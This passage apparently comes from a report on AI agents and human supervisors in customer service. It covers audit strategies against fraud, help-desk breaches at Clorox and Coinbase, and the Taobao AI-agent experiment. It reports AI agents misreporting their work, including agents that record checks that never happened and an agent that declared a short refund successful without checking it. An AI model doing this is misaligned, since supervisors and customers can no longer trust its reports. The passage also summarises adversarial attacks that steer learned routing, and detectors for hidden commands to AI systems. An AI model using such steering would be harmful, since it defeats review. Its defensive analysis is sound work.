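Computer security teams face a similar problem when software raises more alerts than they can investigate. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models an auditor with a fixed budget who chooses which types of alert to examine, and attackers who respond by switching to a different violation or giving up. Most of the alerts come from ordinary work.

Suppose a company receives 50 claims for $200 and 50 claims for $100 each hour, and its supervisors can review 50 in total. They catch 90% of the false claims they review, and attackers who are caught face no penalty. If supervisors review all the $200 claims, an attacker can make a false $100 claim with no risk of being caught. If they review half of each type, a false $200 claim is worth $110 on average. They do best by reviewing about 70% of the $200 claims and 30% of the $100 claims, chosen at random,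 which makes a false claim of either type worth about $73 on average.

A company with a long queue might rank requests by their value per minute of work. If the $100 and $200 claims had the same p and handling time, this would put all the $200 claims first. That ranking is right if p stays the same, but attackers who understand it will switch to the $100 claims. The company can correct for this by reserving some supervisor time for randomly chosen low-ranked requests.

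Real attackers know less than this example assumes. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that attackers can't predict how many false alarms there will be on a given day. An attacker therefore can't know exactly how likely a review is, even if the company publishes its policy.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers people who misreport private information to obtain benefits or credit. The auditor commits to a policy chosen on the assumption that the claimants will reach the worst equilibrium. The paper gives efficient methods for finding the best policy, including when the audit budget is limited. Some of its policies respond to the overall pattern of reports. With such a policy, a company could review more damage claims in a week when their number doubles without explanation.

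There is still little research on fraud queues. *PixSim* (2026) simulates instant payments that settle permanently if an analyst doesn't review them before a hold expires. It notes that earlier work accounts for analysts' limited workloads and fatigue, but that nobody had used the standard theory of admitting jobs to a queue to study fraud review in such a payment system. A refund that the company pays automatically after a set time would have the same weakness, because an attacker would only have to wait.

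### Attacks on learned rules for handing over

When a company trains software to decide who handles a request, attackers can try to mislead that software even if they can't fool the people who handle the requests. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* measured this on an image-labelling task with simulated experts. Small changes to the images, designed to send them to the wrong decision-maker, reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. Changes that steered images to the weakest expert reduced accuracy to 13.4%.

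Training against such attacks raised these two figures to 49.8% and 64.8%, but accuracy without an attack fell to 67.0%. A service desk should not expect the same numbers, because its customers send chat messages rather than images and usually can't calculate the most damaging change. Steering is still a realistic concern if some supervisors are known to be more lenient. A company can reduce this risk by assigning each case at random to one of the supervisors qualified to handle it.

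*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested classifiers that can decline doubtful cases. One standard method, which already included training against attacks, fell from 85% to 52% accuracy under attack. Its error rate on the cases it kept, averaged over all possible rates of declining, rose from 3.4% to 15.4%. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, so declining low-confidence cases still worked. But it would have had to decline about half the cases to avoid most of its errors, which is more than a human queue planned for normal days could handle.

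Escalating more cases helps only if the reviewer judges them well. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) studies software that allows, blocks or escalates messages that may contain hidden commands to an AI system. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each of the three detectors tested had to send over 91.8% of all messages to a second language model. The system then blocked between 40.6% and 45.8% of harmless messages. The second model had a false-alarm rate of 98.6% on the data used to set its threshold. A company could keep its rate of wrongly granted requests similarly low by refusing nearly every customer.

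*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) is about software that sends easy questions to cheap models, but its advice also applies to escalation. Users may try to tell the software how to classify their messages, so nothing a user writes should be able to relax the rules.

The paper also warns that if the agent grants a false claim and nobody discovers it, a version retrained on past decisions may learn that such claims are legitimate. Attackers could cause this deliberately by submitting many similar claims. Randomly selected cases that supervisors have investigated are much safer training data, because attackers can't choose which of their claims are selected.

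## Human supervisors as targets of deception

Several of the worked examples assume, purely for illustration, that supervisors grant 10% of the illegitimate requests they review. A support desk that skips its identity check may let every impostor through, and an attacker who bribes a worker doesn't have to deceive anyone.

### Clorox's help desk

The American cleaning-products maker Clorox hired the IT company Cognizant to run the phone desk where Clorox employees recovered lost passwords. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack that began at that desk. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that someone posing as an employee phoned the desk repeatedly on 11 August 2023, and that staff granted every request without verifying the caller's identity.

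The staff could issue passwords, reset the second proof of identity at login, and change the phone number that received an employee's login codes. The caller allegedly got them to do all three for one employee, then used the same method on a second employee, who worked in IT security and had privileged access to the network.

The suit says staff followed none of the steps in Clorox's reset procedure. They were required to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the account's username and the name of the employee's manager. After a reset, they had to email the employee and the manager.

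The fallback questions would have been a weak obstacle, because an outsider can often find out who somebody's manager is. The email to the manager might have worked better, since it would have reached someone the caller had not impersonated, in time to ask the real employee about it.

Clorox says it noticed the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million and says it spent $49 million on repairs. Its insurers have paid $100 million.

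Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. The partial transcripts described in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) look bad for Cognizant. In one, the caller says they have no password and the worker offers to provide it. But both companies could be partly right, because the workers may have ignored the procedure and Clorox may have relied on one that workers were able to ignore.

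### Bribed support workers at Coinbase

Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported that criminals seeking customer records from Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, bribed overseas support agents rather than deceiving them.

Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* lists the customer data these workers could see: names, addresses, dates of birth, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, images of identity documents, balances and transaction histories. They could not see passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency, so the criminals could not take customers' money directly. Instead, the criminals contacted customers, pretended to work for Coinbase and persuaded some of them to send the money.

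The company's entry in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected and dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025. A lawsuit against TaskUs, a contractor that employed some of the workers, alleges that the thefts began in September 2024. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports the suit's claim that the criminals paid $200 per photo of a customer's account. One worker allegedly took up to 200 photos a day, which would have earned up to $40,000 a day.

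The suit also accuses team leaders and operations managers of taking part. TaskUs rejects the allegations. It says that it found only two employees who stole customer data and that the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff and other contractors. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

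Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025). It paid out $311.2 million in customer reimbursements and direct legal costs in 2025, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,480 for each person whose data leaked. Most of them probably lost nothing, so those who sent money must have lost far more on average.

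It is less clear which check was missing, but it may have been a control on which accounts staff could open. At six minutes a case, a supervisor in the illustrative company deals with about 80 customers in an eight-hour shift. Someone who photographs 200 accounts a day, as alleged, is probably opening many that have nothing to do with a current case. Software could refuse to open those accounts, or at least count them and alert somebody outside the team.

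### Whether a supervisor can recognise an impostor

A stolen customer record contains much of what support staff typically ask for to confirm identity, so an impostor who has bought one can recite the date of birth and the last four digits without hesitating. The honest tablet buyer, who had forgotten the email address and the order number, would sound less convincing.

A supervisor at a large company also usually can't detect an impostor by voice, because the supervisor has never heard the real customer. An impostor therefore seldom needs software that can imitate the customer's voice. Voice cloning is more dangerous where staff know the person being imitated, for example when someone who sounds like their manager phones to approve an exception.

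A weak ability to spot impostors also helps very little when impostors are rare. If one caller in 20 is an impostor, and a supervisor suspects 60% of the impostors and 40% of the honest callers, refusing everyone they suspect would turn away nearly 13 honest callers for each impostor.

Reminding staff of the rules may not be enough either. Clorox alleges in its suit that its service desk manager met weekly with the managers of the Cognizant team to go over rules and updates. If the allegations are true, the workers then broke those rules on every call. One plaintiff's account of one desk can't show that training never works. But a reset tool that stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller's identity would not have depended on workers remembering the rules.

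### Busy midwives and emergency doctors

Even conscientious staff make decisions differently when they are busy. Some of the best measurements of this effect come from hospitals, where later records give some indication of whether a decision was right.

In the maternity study mentioned earlier, Freeman and colleagues analysed 16,355 births over five years at a British hospital where midwives handled most deliveries and could call in a doctor. The midwives earned fixed salaries, so they had no financial reason to prefer one treatment over another. The researchers compared a low workload of 0.39 patients per midwife with a high one of 1.90, and adjusted for differences between patients.

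In the simpler cases, where labour had started on its own, the estimated share of mothers who got an epidural fell from 32.0% to 22.8%. In the complex cases, where the hospital had induced labour, the share of deliveries led by a doctor rose from 37.1% to 42.3%. Busy midwives therefore cut back on an optional service in the simpler cases and passed more of the complex cases to doctors.

Across all births, workload seemed to have no effect on referrals. Mothers who have an epidural are more likely to need a doctor, so the cut in epidurals reduced referrals in simple cases, which hid the increase in complex ones. A service desk that tracks only its average approval rate could make the same mistake, because that rate might stay level on busy days while supervisors refuse more small claims and approve more large ones.

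Not all the cutbacks were harmful, such as the shorter hospital stays after birth for simple cases. At a service desk, the harm from a shortcut depends on which steps supervisors treat as optional. They can leave out a friendly closing message with little harm, but if they skip the identity check, an attacker could take over an account.

*Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2020), a later version of the emergency department study described earlier, measured errors more directly. In a model of the department without its separate observation unit, going from very quiet to very crowded raised unnecessary admissions by 27.1% and reduced wrongful discharges by 17.2%. The doctors seem to have admitted more people who didn't need a bed to protect themselves and their patients from the more frightening mistake of sending home someone who was seriously ill.

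The evidence is stronger for the rise in unnecessary admissions than for the change in wrongful discharges. In the 2017 version, Freeman and colleagues estimated similar changes of 24.2% and 15.0%, but the margin of error for wrongful discharges included zero. They counted a discharge as wrongful if the patient returned within seven days and the hospital then admitted them, and an admission as unnecessary if the patient went home within 24 hours with no recorded treatment.

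When short of time, service desk supervisors probably tend to make the error that worries them least, as other people do. If a supervisor with 20 customers waiting refuses a request, the result is an argument and perhaps a complaint. Granting it ends the conversation, and the company may not discover a false claim until weeks later, if ever. Busy supervisors will probably grant too much, unless the company blames them heavily for fraud losses, in which case they may refuse too much. A company can find out which error its supervisors make by comparing investigated decisions from quiet and busy hours.

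Suppose, using the hospital's 27% as a rough guide, that crowding raises the share of illegitimate requests that supervisors wrongly grant from 10% to 12.7%. For an account recovery with p = 0.5 and L = $5,000, the expected loss from supervisors' mistakes rises from $250 to about $318. That $68 increase is larger than the $46 that one more escalation costs in delay when the queue is long. For the $200 refund at the same p, the increase is less than $3, so the delay matters more.

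### A slower desk for uncertain cases

The same hospital data support giving uncertain cases to people who are not under time pressure. Freeman and colleagues estimate that, for patients who passed through the observation unit, the rate of unnecessary admission was 5.06%, compared with 11.06% without the unit, and the rate of wrongful discharge was 1.05%, compared with 3.10%.

Lower-risk patients did no better in the unit than in the main department, and the researchers estimate that filling the unit at random would have removed more than half of its benefit. A company that sent every escalation to a slow desk would similarly waste most of the effort.

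Staffing the unit took people from the main department, which then became crowded more often, but the two together still made fewer errors than one large department would have. The researchers estimate that enlarging the unit from 9.9% of patients to 25%, with resources taken from the main department, could cut unnecessary admissions by up to another 33%. A service desk might not gain as much, because splitting a small team lengthens waits.

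The slow desk also needs protection from pressure created by the live queue. In the 2017 analysis, doctors sent more patients to the unit when the main department was crowded, and the unit then made more avoidable admissions. Supervisors on the slow desk should be able to leave a case until the next day even when the live queue is long.

### What the supervisor reads at handover

Extra time helps less if the supervisor starts from a misleading account of the case. When an AI agent escalates, the supervisor usually reads a summary first, which the agent writes largely from a conversation that the requester half wrote. The summary can therefore restate the requester's false claims in the company's neutral language, which makes them look more like findings.

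This can happen even if nobody is trying to influence the summary. The table shows how the tablet case could look to a supervisor.

| Subject | A summary of the chat | What the company has established |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer verified | Name and zip code matched an account; no confirmation through a contact address on file |
| Gift card | Card thrown away | No one has checked its balance or recent use |
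| Mastercard | Valid card on the profile | The customer did not use it for this order |
| Earlier offer | Agent agreed to refund the Mastercard | The agent made the offer by mistake, and the gate blocked it |

Every entry in the middle column has some basis, and together they make the refund look almost settled. But the right-hand column shows that the two most important facts, who is asking and where the gift card is, are still unresolved.

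A better handover lists the facts from the company's systems separately from the requester's claims, which should be in the requester's own words. The systems should fill in the facts directly, because agents sometimes record checks that never happened, like the technician's report on the sofa. The handover should also list any earlier refusals. It still needs to include the claims because an honest customer with an unusual problem may have no other evidence.

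This takes some engineering work and gives the supervisor more to read. A record may also be wrong because of an earlier deception. If an impostor has already persuaded somebody to change the phone number on an account, the system will display the new number as fact. The handover should therefore show when each contact detail last changed and what check the company made at the time.

### Calling back a known number

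A supervisor can settle some doubts about a customer's identity by contacting the account holder through a phone number or address that the company has had on file for a long time. This check doesn't depend on the supervisor detecting a lie, so it works equally well when the supervisor is tired.

Suppose a callback takes three minutes and a third of the illustrative company's 100 hourly escalations need one. Average handling time would rise from six minutes to seven. With 12 supervisors, the mean wait would rise from 81 seconds to almost 19 minutes if nobody gave up. Adding two supervisors would cut the wait to about 75 seconds and cost $60 an hour, or $1.80 per callback. For account recovery with L = $5,000, that is worthwhile if at least one callback in about 2,800 stops an impostor.

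Callbacks, like other independent checks, block honest customers who have lost their phone. They also don't work if the impostor controls the number. At Clorox, the impostor allegedly got the help desk to replace the number that received login codes, so a later message to the number on file would have gone to the impostor. Whenever contact details change, a company should send a notice to the old ones and keep using them for some time.

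Another drawback of calling customers unexpectedly is that criminals do the same while posing as the company. Coinbase tells customers that it will never phone to ask for login details or a two-factor code, and that they should hang up on anyone who asks them to move funds. A supervisor who calls back and asks security questions trains customers to comply with this kind of request. A confirmation request inside the company's app avoids this problem if the customer can still log in.

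### A second approver

For the most dangerous actions, a company can require two supervisors to agree. If each wrongly grants 10% of illegitimate requests and they judge independently, both will wrongly grant only 1% of them. But supervisors often read the same summary, so the second may repeat the first one's error. The last row of the table assumes that the second does so half the time. The table covers account recovery with L = $5,000 and G = $80, assumes each review costs $10, and leaves out wrongful refusals by supervisors.

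| Reviewers | Illegitimate requests granted | Cost of asking | Upper edge of the escalation band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 10% | $10 | 0.12 |
| Two, judging independently | 1% | $20 | 0.46 |
| Two, with the second often repeating the first's error | 5% | $20 | 0.18 |

A second supervisor's review loses most of its benefit if it only confirms what the first supervisor wrote. The second supervisor should therefore see the verified facts before seeing the first one's decision, or carry out a different check.

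Adding a second independent supervisor reduces the expected loss by 0.09pL. For account recovery, this reduction exceeds the second supervisor's added cost of $10 when p is above about 0.02. For the $200 refund, p would have to be above 0.56, so a company shouldn't demand two approvals for ordinary refunds.

Requiring two supervisors to approve a request also means that more honest customers are wrongly refused. If each supervisor independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, almost 10% will fail to get both approvals. When the supervisors disagree, the company could ask the customer for better evidence instead of refusing the request.

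A second approver also makes bribery harder, because the attacker must bribe two people and either might report the offer. This protection is weak if both belong to the same corrupt team, as some workers and their team leaders did according to the suit against TaskUs. Choosing the second approver at random from another team, or from another company if a contractor runs the desk, makes it much harder for the attacker to know whom to bribe. A second approver does not stop a worker from selling customer data, because looking at an account requires no approval.

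### Narrower staff permissions

The Clorox and Coinbase cases differ most in what the workers could do. The Clorox desk, like Meta's support assistant, could allegedly give a stranger everything needed to gain access. Coinbase's support workers could only view customer data, so the criminals then had to deceive customers one at a time.

Coinbase still paid out $311.2 million, so read access needs limits too. A company can let supervisors open only the accounts in their current cases, hide images of identity documents unless a case requires them, and cap how many accounts each person can view in a day. It can also let customers control some permissions. Coinbase, for example, advises customers to turn on a setting that allows transfers only to destinations they have approved in advance. The setting protects customers only if neither a support worker nor a caller can quickly turn it off.

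These limits slow down honest work. A supervisor who cannot open a related account may miss a pattern of fraud, and a customer with an unusual problem may have to wait for a colleague with wider access. Even with the limits, a dishonest worker who sees only the 80 customers in a normal shift could earn $16,000 a day by selling one photo per customer at the alleged price of $200.

Someone must also keep the power to make exceptions, and attackers will look for that person. The Clorox caller allegedly moved from an ordinary employee's account to one in IT security for this reason. The few supervisors who can override a check should therefore have no public phone line and should need a second approver for every override. Before an override takes effect, the company should notify the account holder using the contact details that were on file before the request.

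## Transferring the customer: timing, effort and satisfaction

A supervisor with good checks and narrow permissions can still take over too late. By then the customer may have explained the problem several times to software that couldn't solve it. Research has measured how such delays affect ordinary customers, most thoroughly in an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform.

### The Taobao experiment

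In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 of Taobao's customer service workers into two groups by employee ID. For the last 17 days of the month, 302 of them supervised an AI agent on standardised problems and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats, using the first half of August, when neither group had the AI agent, as a baseline.

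Only 5.8% of the chats were simple enough for the AI agent. Of these, the ones in the AI group were 16.8% shorter than they would otherwise have been, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned within seven days with the same problem did not change significantly.

Despite that last result, the AI agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. The estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 5. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The ratings are also limited because customers rated only 17% of chats.

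Workers in the AI group finished chats that the AI agent never touched 1.8% faster, and customers rated these chats 0.091 points higher. The workers also switched away from them less often, presumably because the AI agent had taken over some of the conversations they would otherwise have had open at the same time. The small gain on these chats, which made up 94% of the total, roughly balanced a large loss on the other 6%, and the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once the AI agent handled more than about 18% of chats, but the gain would probably grow as the agent took on more work.

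### Four ways a chat could go

The AI agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. Monitoring software triggered a technical escalation when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and an emotional escalation when the customer sounded frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors could also choose to take over before the software reacted.

The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that humans handled from start to finish.

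| How the chat went | Share of AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| AI agent alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.858 |

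Wang and colleagues treated the coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of duration as percentage changes, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversion gives durations about 50% longer for emotional escalations and about 48% shorter for chats that the AI agent finished alone.

Technical escalations went well. Customers spent more time in the chat but were as satisfied as those who had talked to a human throughout. Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure.

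Customers who never dealt with a human (bottom row) came back no more often than others, so the AI agent had apparently solved their problems. Yet they gave almost the same low ratings as customers in emotional escalations. Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated. If so, the low ratings after emotional escalations also partly reflect the agent, and a faster takeover could not have fully prevented them.

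### Late takeovers and reduced effort

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of emotional escalations mainly to timing. Technical escalations and supervisors' own interventions tended to come early in a chat, while emotional escalations came late. Judging from the paper's averages, customers had nearly seven exchanges with the AI agent before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one.

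In one such exchange from the paper's example chats, a customer had paid 653 for an order but received a refund of 598. The AI agent apologised, then reported that the refund had been successful and there was no issue. A human worker took over, and the customer asked where the money was. The worker checked the order, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the fee. The agent had confirmed that a refund was made without checking the amount.

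Supervisors also did less after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover. A language model scored their messages, and two research assistants checked a sample of its scores. By these scores, 44% of supervisors took the initiative after an emotional escalation, for example by explaining or following up unprompted, compared with 57% to 58% after the other kinds. They also asked for less information and offered less specific solutions, but showed as much empathy.

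Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after concluding that effort makes no difference. In their account, supervisors believed that they could no longer help a customer who was angry late in a chat. This is plausible, but the measurements don't show what the supervisors were thinking. Another possible explanation is that there were fewer questions left to ask late in a chat. The rise in repeat contacts counts against this, since it suggests that supervisors closed some chats too soon.

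Pay may have contributed too. Workers received a quality bonus for the chats they handled alone, but according to the paper, pay for the AI agent's chats depended only on their number. This gave workers little reason to persist with a difficult customer, though it can't explain why emotional escalations were worse, because the same rule applied to every kind of escalation.

The comparison by type of escalation is also weaker evidence than the main experiment. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI agent but did not randomly assign which chats became emotional, so Wang and colleagues matched each chat with one that a human had handled. They matched on characteristics such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's opening message.

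Matching can make chats alike only at the start. Every chat in the emotional group had a customer who became upset, while many of the matched customers probably never did. So some of the longer duration and lower ratings would have appeared no matter how quickly the supervisor stepped in. Supervisors may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save, which would make their interventions look better than the software's.

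The AI agent was from 2024 and followed scripted procedures for standard problems. A current agent would probably solve more problems alone and communicate better, so the loss in ratings could now be smaller. But it can still keep a customer talking too long, especially when the customer doesn't accept a refusal.

### Continue, warm transfer or cold transfer

Dada and colleagues treat the timing of a transfer as a problem of how to spend a gatekeeper's time. Their model builds on Shumsky and Pinker's, but adds congestion and a choice of transfer. The gatekeeper has a fixed list of possible solutions and tries them in order. Each takes a known time and has a known chance of success. After every failure, the gatekeeper has three options:

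- Continue with the next solution.
- Make a warm transfer, which means waiting with the customer until an expert is free and then explaining the problem.
- Make a cold transfer, which frees the gatekeeper immediately but costs more of the expert's time, because the customer has to start again.

The best option depends on whether another customer is waiting for the gatekeeper and whether an expert is free. A cold transfer is better than a warm one when

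R × (h − 1 + (1 − A)/a + Q/q) ≥ S.

Here R is what the gatekeeper's time earns per period, h is the number of periods the handover takes, and S is the saving in the expert's time from a warm transfer. A is 1 if an expert is free and 0 otherwise, and Q is 1 if a customer is waiting and 0 otherwise. In each period, an expert is free with probability a and a customer arrives with probability q. The bracketed term is the working time the gatekeeper loses by staying with the customer.

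Suppose a period is one minute, the gatekeeper's time earns $0.80 a minute, a handover takes three minutes, and a and q are both 0.5. A warm transfer then costs $1.60 if an expert is free and nobody is waiting, $3.20 if only one of these is true, and $4.80 if no expert is free and a customer is waiting. If a warm transfer saves $4 of the expert's time, the gatekeeper should transfer cold only in the last case.

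In principle, the gatekeeper could need a different rule after every failed attempt. Dada and colleagues tested a simpler policy that sets a maximum number of attempts for each state of congestion. This policy was the best possible in more than 95% of randomly generated cases, and its average loss was at most 0.006%.

They also examined a waiting room for six customers, with two possible solutions and only cold transfers. The best single rule across different arrival rates was to transfer after a failed first attempt if the room was at least half full (three or more customers waiting). This rule was nearly as profitable as a policy chosen separately for each arrival rate.

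The half-full rule suits a first tier staffed by people, where a transfer frees the gatekeeper to help the next customer. With an AI agent, the queue forms in front of the supervisors instead, so a long queue is a reason to transfer fewer customers or hold their requests. Applying the rule to the supervisors' queue would make congestion worse.

The model's chatbot tries every solution it has before transferring a customer, because its time costs almost nothing. But customers have limited patience, and the Taobao results suggest that a long run of failed attempts is a poor use of it. The model also assumes that a chatbot can make only cold transfers. Some commercial agents now pass on the conversation and a summary, so the customer doesn't have to repeat everything even without an introduction.

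### How a chatbot can improve human service

Dada and colleagues also give a numerical example in which a chatbot leads to better service from humans. Without the chatbot, the company's best choice is to employ three gatekeepers who make a cold transfer whenever their first attempt fails. This earns a profit of 1.70 per period.

If the company adds a chatbot that solves about 30% of requests and changes nothing else, profit rises to 2.40. The gatekeepers now have fewer customers, so the company can tell them to keep working on each problem until they solve it. Better service attracts more customers, and profit rises to 2.70. With two gatekeepers instead of three, profit reaches its maximum of 2.82.

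The chatbot doesn't guarantee this improvement. If the company cuts staff and keeps the cold transfers, it still earns 2.76, only about 2% below the maximum. A manager who sees immediate wage savings but is unsure whether better service will attract customers could easily choose the worse service.

The higher ratings for human-handled chats on Taobao fit the idea that a chatbot frees human agents' time for other customers. But the gain was small, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it brought in any business.

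### What customers think of transfers

In July 2023, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan asked 202 people in the United States to imagine needing help with their wifi or phone plan (*Operational Strategies for Customer Service*). About 72% preferred a warm transfer to a cold one. Their average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 with warm transfers and 2.53 with cold ones. Most based these ratings on their last such transfer, but some had never had one and had to guess.

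Dada and colleagues write that people preferred warm transfers even when told the wait might be longer. But the descriptions in the appendix mention a possible wait with either kind of transfer, not a longer one with a warm transfer. The survey therefore shows that people dislike explaining themselves twice, but it is weak evidence of how long they would wait to avoid it.

Some people would rather avoid a possible transfer. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked participants to choose repeatedly between queuing for a human who would certainly solve the problem and starting immediately with a chatbot that might fail. If the chatbot failed, they then had to queue for a human.

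In the shorter version, a typical choice was between 20 seconds in a queue followed by 20 seconds with a human, and 20 seconds with a chatbot that had a 50% chance of success and added another 40 seconds if it failed. Both options averaged 40 seconds. The researchers varied the times and the chatbot's success rate, and made participants sit through three of their choices so that choosing badly wasted their time.

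Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the chatbot in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. The experiment separated several reasons for picking it less often:

- Dislike of transfers. When the researchers removed all mention of chatbots and all uncertainty, people picked the process with two stages only 4.47 times out of 11, or 4.32 times when the waits were twice as long.
- Dislike of risk. They picked it even less often when they didn't know whether they would need the second stage.
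- Dislike of chatbots. Describing the first stage as a chatbot reduced its use further, but only when the waits were longer.

When a human and a chatbot offered the same service, people showed no preference: 56 of 113 chose the human. Most of the reluctance therefore came from the possible transfer, which better technology can make rarer. The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, emphasises that people use chatbots less when the stakes are higher. The stakes in these experiments were only a minute or two of waiting, so the results are weak evidence of how someone worried about losing $989.70 or an account would choose.

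People had good reason to expect a transfer. In the researchers' survey of 400 people about recent experiences, chatbots had solved the problem in 34% to 42% of cases and humans in 79% to 87%. These figures may be out of date. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that customer service chatbots built on language models outperform older ones that follow fixed rules.

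Kagan and colleagues also tested two inexpensive remedies. Showing people the average total time for each option increased their use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer. When waits were shorter, people were more willing to use a chatbot that said when it couldn't solve a problem than one that always suggested something.

In simulations based on these choices, staffing costs fell by up to 14.7% when customers had a slightly shorter wait for a human after the chatbot failed, because more people were willing to try the chatbot first. Adding both remedies raised the saving to as much as 19.7%. Shortening the wait is a better approach than making the human hard to find for a company whose customers can ask for one at any time and, in some places, have a legal right to one.

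### How people decide when to transfer

When humans staff the first tier, the person who knows most about a problem usually decides whether to transfer it. Hathaway and colleagues used an online game to test how well people make this decision. Players had limited time and earned 100 points for each request they solved. The first attempt at a request took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of success. If it failed, players could either make a second attempt, which always worked but took longer, or transfer the request and start a new one.

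The correct choice is the one that earns more points per unit of time. If players always transfer after a failure, they earn an average of 50 points every 10 units, or 5 per unit. If they always make a second attempt and it takes 30 units, they earn an average of 100 points every 25 units, or 4 per unit, so transferring earns 25% more. If the second attempt takes only 15 units, continuing is better because it earns 5.7 per unit.

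Some players also lost 10 points as a penalty for each transfer. The researchers adjusted the length of the second attempt so that they could compare players with and without the penalty when transferring was equally profitable for both. When transferring was 12.5% better than continuing, players transferred 65% of failed requests without a penalty but only 55% with one. Across the experiment, the penalty reduced transfers by about 14 percentage points beyond what its effect on earnings justified. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared when transferring was about 25% better, which suggests that people overreact to a penalty mainly when the right choice is hard to see.

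A second experiment varied whether anyone was waiting in the queue. Transferring is less useful when nobody is waiting, because the player then sits idle until the next request arrives. With a second attempt of 30 units, players transferred 65% of failed requests when someone was waiting and 40% when nobody was. Their mistakes showed no consistent bias towards or away from transferring. In both experiments, players made the best choice about two thirds of the time.

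Managers who want fewer unnecessary transfers would therefore do better to show staff the length of the queue than to fine them for each transfer. The same probably applies to supervisors who watch an AI agent. If taking over a chat counts against them, they will tend to wait, and the Taobao results suggest that waiting is harmful.

The players had no reason to care about the customer except to earn points, and every request was genuine. A supervisor who can't tell whether a customer is lying has a harder decision, because the time and the length of the queue don't show whether the next question is worth asking.

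### Anger and contested requests

None of these studies measured attackers. On Taobao, an attacker who got a refund by lying would probably have had no reason to contact the company again about it and might well have left five stars, so the fraud would have scored as good service on both measures of quality. A careful supervisor who refused the same request could have received a low rating and another contact within the week.

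Companies should therefore avoid basing supervisors' pay on customer ratings if those supervisors decide contested requests. Ratings are still useful for judging whether a supervisor was clear and polite, as long as the company compares ratings of refusals only with those of other refusals. To judge the decisions, it has to investigate a sample of them.

For honest customers who are upset, the Taobao results favour an earlier transfer. Making the monitoring software more sensitive to frustration would achieve this, but it would also transfer people who would have calmed down. Suppose ten of the illustrative company's 100 escalations an hour are angry customers, and a more sensitive setting would reach them earlier but add five unnecessary transfers an hour. Escalations would rise to 105 an hour, adding about $51 an hour in waiting costs.

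If earlier transfers prevented the whole six-point rise in repeat contacts, the company would avoid 0.6 contacts an hour, saving about $6. Assuming that each departure costs $80, it would have to stop at least one in 18 of the angry customers from leaving to justify the rest of the cost, which seems achievable. In a busy hour, when each extra escalation costs $46, it would have to stop one in four.

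This calculation assumes that customers don't change their behaviour. Once people learn that angry messages bring a human sooner, calm customers have a reason to send them too, and most of these customers will be honest. If this happened in only 1.5% of the company's contacts, escalations would reach 115 an hour and the mean wait would rise to about ten minutes.

Attackers can feign anger, which may get them less scrutiny as well as a shorter wait. Taobao's supervisors asked for slightly less information after emotional escalations. For a routine question, this mattered mainly because it left some customers dissatisfied, but for a contested refund, asking for less information means checking less. An unpleasant conversation, like a long queue, may also tempt a supervisor to grant the request. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether this happened, so the danger is only an inference from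 how the supervisors behaved.

A safer trigger is an event that would anger an honest customer and that the company's own systems record. In the tablet case, the AI agent offered a refund to the Mastercard and the customer accepted, but the gate then blocked it. The complaint was predictable, so the agent could have brought in a supervisor at that moment, before the customer had to argue. Other such events include a system error during an identity check and a refund smaller than the amount the agent promised.

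The company would have to choose these events carefully. In TACT-Bench, coded checks blocked an action about 26 times per 1,000 honest conversations. Escalating every such case would raise the illustrative company's escalations from 100 to about 126 an hour, more than its 12 supervisors can handle. Escalating only when the agent has already promised the blocked action would produce far fewer. An attacker might still trick the agent into making a promise, but the supervisor would see that the promise broke a rule and that a check had blocked the action.

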